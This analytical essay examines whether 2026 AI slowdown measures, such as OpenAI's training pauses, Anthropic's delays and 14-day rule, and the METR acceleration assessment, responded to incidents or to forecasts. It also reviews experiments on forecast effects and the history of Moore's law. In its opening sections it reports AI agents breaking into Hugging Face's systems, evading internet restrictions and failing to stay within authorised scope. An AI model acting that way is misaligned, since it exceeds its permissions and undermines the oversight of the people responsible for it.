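Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later 1,224. They gave a forecast as their reason, writing that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI" research (text in Don't Worry About the Vase, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The intrusion may have won the letter some signatures, but the organisers probably started collecting signatures across rival companies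 before they knew who was responsible for the intrusion.

The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the American government to help develop the tools for doing so. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and Mowshowitz also reads the letter as a request to prepare. The next day Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the change of mood to that summer's leaps in capabilities and describes a growing consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

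Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as part of its response to the intrusion. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face intrusion. He conceded that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

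Amodei's argument depended on both the incident and the forecast. The incident showed that agents could pursue goals nobody had given them, and the forecast made a fairly harmless event a reason for every company to slow down. If he had expected AI capabilities to stop improving, he could have treated the intrusion as a fault for OpenAI to fix. He also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. His case for acting in 2026 therefore rests partly on what existing models can do.

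Also in September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that some of the paper's tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. This forecast came out after OpenAI's August pause, so it cannot explain the pause.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause. The Press Trust of India quotes it as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and attributes the decision to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Associated Press instead connects the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Neither agency gives a forecast as the reason.

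Three days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reports that Trump described the accord as a way for companies to "self-police".

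| Date in 2026 | Measure | Main reason given | Type of reason | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' letter | AI may soon automate AI research | Forecast | Nothing directly |
| 18 August | OpenAI's first training pause | The Hugging Face intrusion | Incident | Some training, for two weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Faster progress and the intrusion | Trend and incident, with a forecast of damage | Nothing directly |
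| By 25 September | OpenAI's broader pause | Agents that evaded restrictions | Incident | Work with tools on its most capable models |
| 28 September | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in tests | Test result | A public release |
| 29 September | White House accord | Companies should police themselves | None of the three | Nothing directly |

OpenAI's training pauses both followed incidents. The letter and the essay relied more on forecasts, and neither directly stopped any training. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra most resembles a scheme that Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed years earlier, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work and the other developers are told, so that they can pause too. The scheme does not depend on predicting when AGI will arrive. However, OpenAI acted alone, and it withheld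 a release, which need not slow its research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, soon tested Amodei's claim about faster progress. It had access to internal data at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It reviewed training data, computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

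METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories, so the industry as a whole may have sped up less than Anthropic. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

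METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% came from the use of AI in research. If progress went from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share of the increase would be

0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 0.72

and without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times the old rate. METR calls the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. They had answered quickly, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

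Readers can't check the most important part of this work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He worried that rivals would copy a method, which they could do without believing any forecast. But the published estimate might still encourage rivals by suggesting that using AI heavily in research is worthwhile.

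Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of that report, Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

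*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had told investors in its amended prospectus that no existing model had crossed such a threshold.

### What companies, legislators and investors did next

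Anthropic kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report and ten days before its shares began trading.

On 30 November Anthropic announced several measures to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

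METR's report cannot have caused the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches points out that before the report came out, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October. The data that METR reviewed could still have influenced the decision, because Anthropic's managers had the data before METR did. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". He said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

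The 14-day rule is the best example of a measure based on a forecast. Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet build its own successor but thinks it may be able to "in the near future", and the rule restricts that use of AI. METR's report may also have contributed to the rule, since it came out 25 days earlier and dealt with the same subject.

The rule itself will probably cost Anthropic very little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it far too small and assumes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. But even that is too high, because Anthropic can keep using its older models while it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research runs at 2 times its unaided speed with the old model and would run at 2.5 times with the new one.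 The work done during the wait would have taken

14 × 2 / 2.5 = 11.2 days

with the new model, so the rule costs 2.8 days per generation. Under the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, the cost would be 12 to 18 days. If each model were five times as useful for research as the last one, however, a 90-day wait would cost 72 days. The rule therefore matters most in the runaway case it is meant to prevent.

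Anthropic's share offering makes its motives harder to judge. A company selling shares benefits if investors think its technology is improving quickly and its managers are careful, and METR's report and Amodei's essay could support both impressions. McCandlish said the process that led to METR's report began earlier in the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The timing could be a coincidence, but an investor would have had good reason to read the report as good news about Anthropic's product.

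The warnings did not seem to deter investors. Two weeks after METR's report they paid $83 a share, more than Anthropic had planned to ask. The price later dipped below $83 but had recovered by 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, when it rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. Tech Trenches says that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them, so the essay may not have contributed to the rise.

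Other laboratories had mostly endorsed Amodei's September appeal. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk did too, but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google kept releasing models, including four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan website.

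There is less evidence that legislators responded. Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, and Amodei was still asking for a law at the end of November. No bill or subpoena based on METR's findings appears to have followed by early December.

### Did progress slow down?

Nobody has measured how much these steps delayed AI, but six weeks is short compared with the acceleration that METR estimated. Suppose Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks of a year and advanced at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46. Its average would be

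1.9 × 46 / 52 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate. The real loss would be smaller, because a company can keep improving its existing models while it postpones the next one. Forecasters did not conclude that the slowdown had made their predictions obsolete either. The AI Futures Project moved its dates closer in November, largely because of METR's report.

Withholding models can also make progress look slower than it is. Anthropic's unreleased models show that its rate of progress has changed, but Mowshowitz notes that someone who examined only its public models could argue that the rate had stayed the same, apart from one jump. If companies release fewer of their best models, public trend data will flatten even when research continues at full speed, and forecasters who extend those trends may wrongly move their dates later.

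### Warnings as a reason to race

A warning that AI is accelerating can also strengthen the case for racing a rival country. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, also disagreed with Amodei. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

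These statements show that the warnings failed to persuade, but not that the warnings made anyone go faster. Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting rules for large AI models in January 2025, long before anyone measured an acceleration at Anthropic. *Global Times* objected to what it saw as an American plan to exclude China, and could have objected even if AI had been improving more slowly. There would be better evidence for the racing argument if a government raised its AI budget or dropped a safety rule and gave the acceleration as its reason.

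The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This limited step looks more like a response to incidents than to forecasts of self-improving AI.

Rivalry limited how much Amodei was willing to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead. Amodei also admits that Anthropic's own strategy has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve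 their safety practices.

### How to recognise a heeded warning

What a company restricts can suggest whether it is responding to an incident or a forecast. After an incident, it has reason to restrict whatever went wrong. OpenAI's September pause covered models' use of tools, which is how its agents had reached outside systems. A company that heeds a forecast restricts something that has not yet caused trouble, which fits the 14-day rule.

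The conditions for resuming work also help show whether forecasts influenced the slowdown measures. OpenAI said it would restart training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press, and it could meet that condition without any change in AGI forecasts. If Anthropic shortened its waiting period because forecasters had moved their predicted date for self-improving AI to 2035, the forecast would clearly have influenced its decision.

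Comparing companies suggests that incidents mattered more than forecasts, though the evidence is weak. All the companies had access to the same public forecasts, but OpenAI had the most serious incident and announced the broadest pause, while Google kept releasing models. However, Google may also have had less alarming results from its own models, and Anthropic, whose models had been involved in milder incidents, says its delay was not a response to one.

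Records made before the July intrusion would be the best evidence. If Anthropic had already drafted a waiting period in June, the intrusion could not have been its original cause. As Tech Trenches complains, outsiders cannot even confirm that Anthropic planned to start pretraining in November. Embedded evaluators with employee-level access could record each training run's planned date, any change to it and the reasons managers gave at the time.

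## Experiments that give people and firms a forecast

By the autumn of 2026, anyone who read a forecast of self-improving AI had probably also heard about the Hugging Face intrusion and the latest models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the news. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a forecast. Both groups live through the same news about AI capabilities, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from what the researchers showed them.

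An experiment can measure a forecast's effect on investment even when forecasters compute the forecast from test results that investors can also see. In that case, researchers cannot isolate the forecast's own effect using ordinary data. But if they show a random half of investors a higher forecast, and those investors believe it, both halves still have the same test results, so the difference in their average investment is the effect of the higher forecast.

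However, a message that changes one belief may also remind people of a subject they had stopped thinking about, or hint at the answer the researchers want. The best test of an AGI date's effect would therefore give everyone the same text and vary only the year.

### A date of 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to this design in a study of 2,440 American adults. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), they randomly assigned people to read no forecast or to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job losses. Nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecast groups were more worried about unemployment than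 the group that read no forecast, but their policy views were the same.

Reading about job losses from AI therefore had some effect, but the date had little. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly. The date probably did not have a large effect on policy views, but the study could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

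According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the 2060 forecast made people more worried about losing jobs within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. Menon and Zhang suspect that many participants found the early date hard to believe. If so, the most dramatic forecasts may be among the least persuasive. But Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, and people who have since used much better models might find an early date more plausible. They also surveyed each person only once, so nobody knows how long the extra worry lasted.

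AI experts were also hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), people with at least a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year's relevant work rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly. Little AI news can arrive in the minutes between the two ratings, so a before-and-after comparison is reasonable. But people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and the readings were arguments about risk rather than forecast dates.

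People may respond more to information about their own job than to a date for AI in general. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with workers. Lergetporer and colleagues told German workers how much of their occupation machines could do, which raised willingness to train by around five percentage points among those in highly automatable jobs. Golin and Rauh found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had limited effects on plans to retrain. Their result on redistribution conflicts with Menon and Zhang's finding on policy, so the evidence on whether such messages change political views is mixed. None of these experiments seems to have tested Chow and colleagues' theoretical prediction that people save less when they expect transformative AI.

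### German tax advisers

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed German tax advisers, as employers, between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the official register and received 1,736 usable responses. They first asked respondents what share of the core tasks in four occupations machines could already do. Three randomly chosen groups then saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. One of these groups saw all four figures. A control group saw only its own answers.

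Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 9 to 13 points. The table shows how a change in beliefs of that size affected their plans.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 |
| Plans further training for staff | 76% | About +5 |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
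| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Adviser's own chance of changing occupation | 11.0% | +1.4 |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | Not significant |
| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | +0.15, not significant |

The advisers became keener on AI but did not change how many people they planned to hire. Brüll and colleagues overstate their result when they say the vacancy data exclude even moderate effects. Only 1.3% of firms post a vacancy, and the 95% confidence interval includes an increase of up to 0.50 percentage points, which would be a rise of more than a third.

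The study did not measure whether the advisers bought any AI tools. Those who had never heard of AI tools for tax work could ask for a link to a page about them, and the information raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points. Clicking is an action, but it takes very little effort. The institute's figures describe what existing technology can do, so the experiment tests the effect of news about capabilities more than the effect of forecasts.

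### Firms that learn what their rivals are doing

Executives often cite fear of rivals as a reason for building data centres. Two large experiments suggest that firms respond to one another, though the firms studied mostly use AI rather than build it.

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms to tell a random half what share of similar firms had adopted AI or robotics. The firms had underestimated this share by about 25 percentage points on average. The information raised the share of firms planning to use robots by 6.7 points, from about 38%. It had no significant effect on plans to use AI, although the study could have missed a modest effect.

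Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders*, found that firms planned to put a larger share of their investment into AI after learning how many of their competitors had already invested in it. In late 2025 they asked 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries what share of their investment over the next year would go to AI. Firms that had learned about their competitors answered 10.13% on average, and the others 8.33%. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, the difference is €18,000.

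The firms had received facts about the past, but they used them to predict what rivals would do next. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it planned to raise AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 points. Expecting more investment by firms in Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies, had no significant effect. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms don't want to fall behind close competitors and may also take a competitor's investment as a sign that AI is worth buying.

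Either way, a forecast could influence firms that never read it. Suppose a forecast persuades 1% of firms to adopt a technology, and others respond as strongly as the Italian firms did for robots, where one point more expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's own planned adoption by 0.704 points. If firms' beliefs kept up with what their competitors did, total adoption would eventually rise by

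1 / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 3.4%

This is a rough upper estimate, because plans don't always lead to purchases and Cullen and colleagues did not find the same response for AI.

The best evidence of a lasting change in behaviour comes from *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025). Menkhoff gave randomly selected German firms information about AI's documented productivity gains and about how many firms in their industry used it. Where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, the information made the firm more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This is a changed decision, the fourth rung on the ladder of evidence. An effect only among respondents who could act on the information is plausible, though results for part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance. Much of the information was again capability news, so the result shows that such news changes decisions but leaves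 open whether a forecast would.

### Inflation and development programmes

The closest evidence on how expectations affect business decisions concerns inflation. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) uses a Bank of Italy survey that regularly gives the latest inflation rate to a random subset of firms but not to the others. Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices, used more credit, and reduced their employment and capital. When the central bank could not cut interest rates further, these firms raised prices more and no longer reduced employment.

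Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion later matched the survey to detailed loan data in *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*. Firms with higher inflation expectations paid higher interest rates on average and changed the mix of their borrowing, but their overall demand for loans stayed the same. A change in expectations can therefore affect some financial decisions without changing how much a company borrows. This matters here because technology companies are now borrowing to build data centres.

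Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville did the closest work on policymakers. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), they gave policymakers, practitioners and researchers results from evaluations of development programmes and measured how their estimates changed. Participants responded more to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

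If officials treat AGI forecasts the same way, they might respond equally to a median of 2032 whether the likely range is 2030 to 2035 or 2027 to 2060. They might also respond more to a forecast of rapid growth than to a warning. But a forecast of AGI can be both good and bad news, so it isn't obvious which response would be stronger.

### How far the results carry over

No published experiment seems to have given AGI forecasts to investors in AI companies or to the executives who set data-centre budgets. Any conclusion about them has to be extrapolated from experiments with the public, tax advisers and ordinary firms.

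Most of the effects are changes in survey answers. People who have just read that AI is useful may feel they ought to tell a researcher that they plan to adopt it, and saying so doesn't commit them to anything. Actual spending needs a finance department's approval and competes with other projects. The German results suggest that some plans do lead to purchases, but these are small purchases by companies that use AI tools. If many firms bought more, the builders of data centres would see higher revenue and might expand, so a forecast could raise capital spending indirectly by increasing demand for AI tools.

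Inflation is also much easier to learn about than AGI. Statistical offices publish a new figure every month, so a firm that guessed wrong finds out quickly and can judge which sources to trust. Someone who believes a forecast of AGI in 2032 may wait years to learn whether it was wrong. That delay could lead people to ignore the forecast or to keep believing a bad one.

Experiments on AI capital spending are harder, because a handful of executives decide most of it. Suppose Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta agreed to an experiment in which two of them, chosen at random, received a forecast early and the other two received it late. There are only six ways to choose the early pair, so even if that pair made the two largest budget increases, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. A larger survey can't solve this, because there are only four such companies.

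### An experiment someone could run

Researchers could instead study the planners of hundreds of companies that rent computing power or buy AI systems:

1. Ask each planner when they expect AGI and how much their company will spend on computing over the next two years.
2. Give everyone the same summary of recent AI models and test results.
3. Show each planner one AGI date, drawn at random from the answers that experts gave to a single survey question.
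4. Ask the first two questions again.
5. A year later, ask once more and collect the company's actual spending and signed contracts.

In the second step, everyone sees the same news about AI capabilities. In the third, each planner sees a real forecast of the same milestone, so the researchers don't have to invent a date or compare forecasts that define AGI differently. They can test whether planners who saw earlier dates spent more.

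The fourth step needs a page that stops planners from going back to their first answers, as Brüll and colleagues did in their survey. In the Italian experiment, firms that received the information had suspiciously accurate "initial" beliefs, probably because some had gone back and corrected them. The last step follows the Italian study's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, under which researchers would question some firms again after twelve months and might also use administrative records.

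To compare planners who saw early dates with those who saw late ones, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ / d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth in computing budgets, and d is the difference between groups that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. If σ is 20 percentage points and d is 5 (both invented), they need about 250 companies in each group. That is feasible for a central bank that already surveys thousands of companies. To detect a difference of 2 points, they would need about 1,570 in each group.

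A similar experiment with legislative staff could offer every office a briefing on an AI bill, record which offices accept, and check a year later which members sponsored AI legislation. The researchers should assign everyone in an office the same forecast, because colleagues talk to each other. Congress is too small for this design. If 100 of its 535 offices took part, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more in the share of offices accepting the briefing. American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, and with 1,400 participating offices the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 7.5 points.

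Neither design could measure the effect of a forecast that everyone has already heard of. If most planners had read *AI 2027* before the experiment began, it would have influenced both groups, and the difference between them would show only the effect of being given one more forecast date.

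## Earlier technology forecasts that shaped investment

Some older forecasts were known across whole industries, and we know how people used them and what happened afterwards. Moore's law helped chipmakers and their suppliers coordinate their spending, a claim about internet traffic helped persuade investors, and traders came to use a formula for option prices every day. These cases are famous partly because the predictions seemed to matter, so they show how a forecast can have influence but not how often that happens.

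### Moore's law before anyone aimed at it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He projected that the doubling would continue for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview, he told Gibbs that he had wanted to convince readers that chips would make electronics cheap, and that the exact rate didn't matter to his argument.

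The prediction soon changed. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explains that Moore had originally expected manufacturers to make larger chips with existing methods, but they also made the components smaller. In 1975 Moore divided the growth since 1960 into three factors:

32 (density) × 20 (chip area) × about 100 ("cleverness") ≈ 65,000

Moore thought engineers had nearly run out of clever design improvements, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Memory chips then improved faster than that, doubling about every 18 months. Mollick (2006) argues that periodic revisions made Moore's law look like a single accurate prediction when it was a series of different ones.

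Memory chips improved faster than the 1975 forecast predicted, which suggests that the forecast did not set the pace. Moore's recollection also suggests that it had little influence at first. In *How Intel Took Moore’s Law from Idea To Ideology* (Schlender, 2002), he said that Intel, which he co-founded in 1968, had not set out to live up to the law. It had developed its technology as fast as made sense and had stayed close to the curve anyway. He said Intel had started pushing deliberately only "over the last few generations of technology".

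*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed his law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors, first at Fairchild and then at Intel. Moore may have underestimated how much he used it in his own account, because he was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. But using the law to sell chips does not show that it determined what either company spent on factories.

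### Roadmaps and Intel's budget

Intel could not keep up with Moore's law on its own because it needed other companies to develop better materials and manufacturing equipment. According to Lécuyer, this is why Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry and helped establish technology roadmaps. Flamm describes how the prediction came to be used to coordinate technology, first informally and then formally.

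The 1994 American roadmap came from SEMATECH, a consortium of 13 chipmakers that together produced over 80% of the country's chips. It set these targets, among others:

| Year | Smallest feature, in microns | Transistors per processor, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.35 | 12 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 64 |
| 2004 | 0.13 | 150 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 350 |
| 2010 | 0.07 | 800 |

*The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets* (Miller and O'Leary, 2002) explains how the consortium produced the roadmap. Its members first assumed that past rates of improvement would continue, then assessed which research could deliver the necessary equipment by each date. Each company decided for itself whether to follow the roadmap.

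Miller and O'Leary also studied how Intel used roadmaps between 1996 and 2000. They interviewed 33 executives and managers and read confidential documents, including the company's capital investment manual. Intel approved an investment proposal only if it had a positive projected return and fit the company's technology roadmap. The chief executive told them that the company's core decisions relied on "a fundamental belief that Moore's Law will continue to be valid".

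The roadmap was valuable because bad timing was expensive. Miller and O'Leary estimated what would have happened if a new manufacturing process had arrived three months later than the Pentium II processor designed for it. Using the old process, Intel would have got 58 good chips from each silicon wafer instead of 120, and each chip would have cost $94 instead of $70. For 20 million chips, the extra cost would have been

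20 million × ($94 − $70) = $480 million

or nearly 6% of Intel's operating income in 1998.

When companies depend on each other like this, many different forecasts can come true. Suppose a chipmaker and its equipment supplier each need at least two years to prepare, and neither wants to be ready before the other. If both believe a published forecast of x years, they will be ready after

f(x) = x if x is at least 2, and f(x) = 2 otherwise

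A forecast of two or three years is self-fulfilling, but a forecast of one year fails even if both companies firmly believe it.

Intel's experience was similar. In 1994 it calculated that a new generation of chips every two years would be more profitable than one every three, and it persuaded the consortium to adopt the faster pace temporarily. But in 1997 Intel found that suppliers would not have equipment for larger silicon wafers ready in time for its 0.18-micron process. It postponed a new processor called Merced because of this delay and problems with the chip's design.

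Intel also spent money to make the roadmap achievable. It formed a group with AMD and Motorola that invested $250 million in research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the most advanced chip factories now use to print smaller features.

By then Moore himself thought the law had become partly self-fulfilling. "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive," he told Gibbs. He added that the curve had helped Japanese manufacturers become formidable competitors, because they could plan ahead once they saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much data as the last.

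The interviews and Intel's approval rules are strong evidence that the roadmap changed decisions, which is the fourth rung on the ladder of evidence. The move to two-year cycles suggests that shared targets also affected the pace of progress. But nobody knows how fast the industry would have moved without a roadmap, and Intel had commercial reasons to speed up anyway.

### Physics and demand

Shared targets worked partly because transistors improve as they shrink. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* explains that a smaller transistor switches faster and uses less power, so manufacturers could put more of them on a chip without producing more heat. This advantage did not last. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore’s Law…Sort of* (2016) quotes an article in *Nature* reporting that heat had already caused the doubling to falter. The industry planned to acknowledge in its next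 roadmap that Moore's law was nearing its end.

Belief in Moore's law and investment in chips could sustain the predicted progress only while it was physically possible. A lack of commitment is unlikely to explain the slowdown. In 1997 Moore estimated that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development, and companies had strong reasons to continue.

Walden Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, doubts that the prophecy was necessary. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) describes his argument that chips follow a learning curve, like many other manufactured products. Each time the total number of switches ever made doubles, the cost of a switch falls by a fixed percentage. The same trend runs from vacuum tubes through single transistors to modern chips. It began before Moore's 1965 article,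 so the article cannot have started it.

But a learning curve relates cost to output and does not determine how fast costs fall each year. Suppose every doubling of total output cuts the cost by 30%, an invented figure. If output doubles every year, the cost falls 30% a year. If output doubles every two years, it falls by

1 − √0.7 ≈ 16% a year

A shared target can therefore speed up progress by leading companies to build factories sooner, provided customers buy the extra chips. Moore thought they usually would, because computers kept using more memory as it got cheaper.

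An investor who knew exactly how many components future chips would have could still have been badly wrong about their price. Flamm calculates that if the number of components on a chip quadruples every three years while its area doubles, and the cost per unit of area stays constant, the cost per component should halve in three years, a fall of 21% a year. Memory prices actually fell by about 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, 20% a year between 1985 and 1994, and 64% a year between late 1995 and late 1998. Trade disputes, government intervention and a surge in demand for personal computers all affected the industry during the slower middle period.

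### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. At that rate it would grow each year by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.5

Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had only about doubled each year since early 1997. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold in four years, whereas the popular claim implied growth by a factor of about 24,800. A network built to match the claim would have been about 1,550 times too large after four years.

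The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold, doubling about every 110 days. People kept repeating it after growth had slowed.

They also changed what it described, from the growth of one company's network to the growth in everyone's use of the internet. Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim to a US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. The paper attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest network operators, and cited a document by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. But O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on UUNET's own network, as Odlyzko wrote three days after that message.

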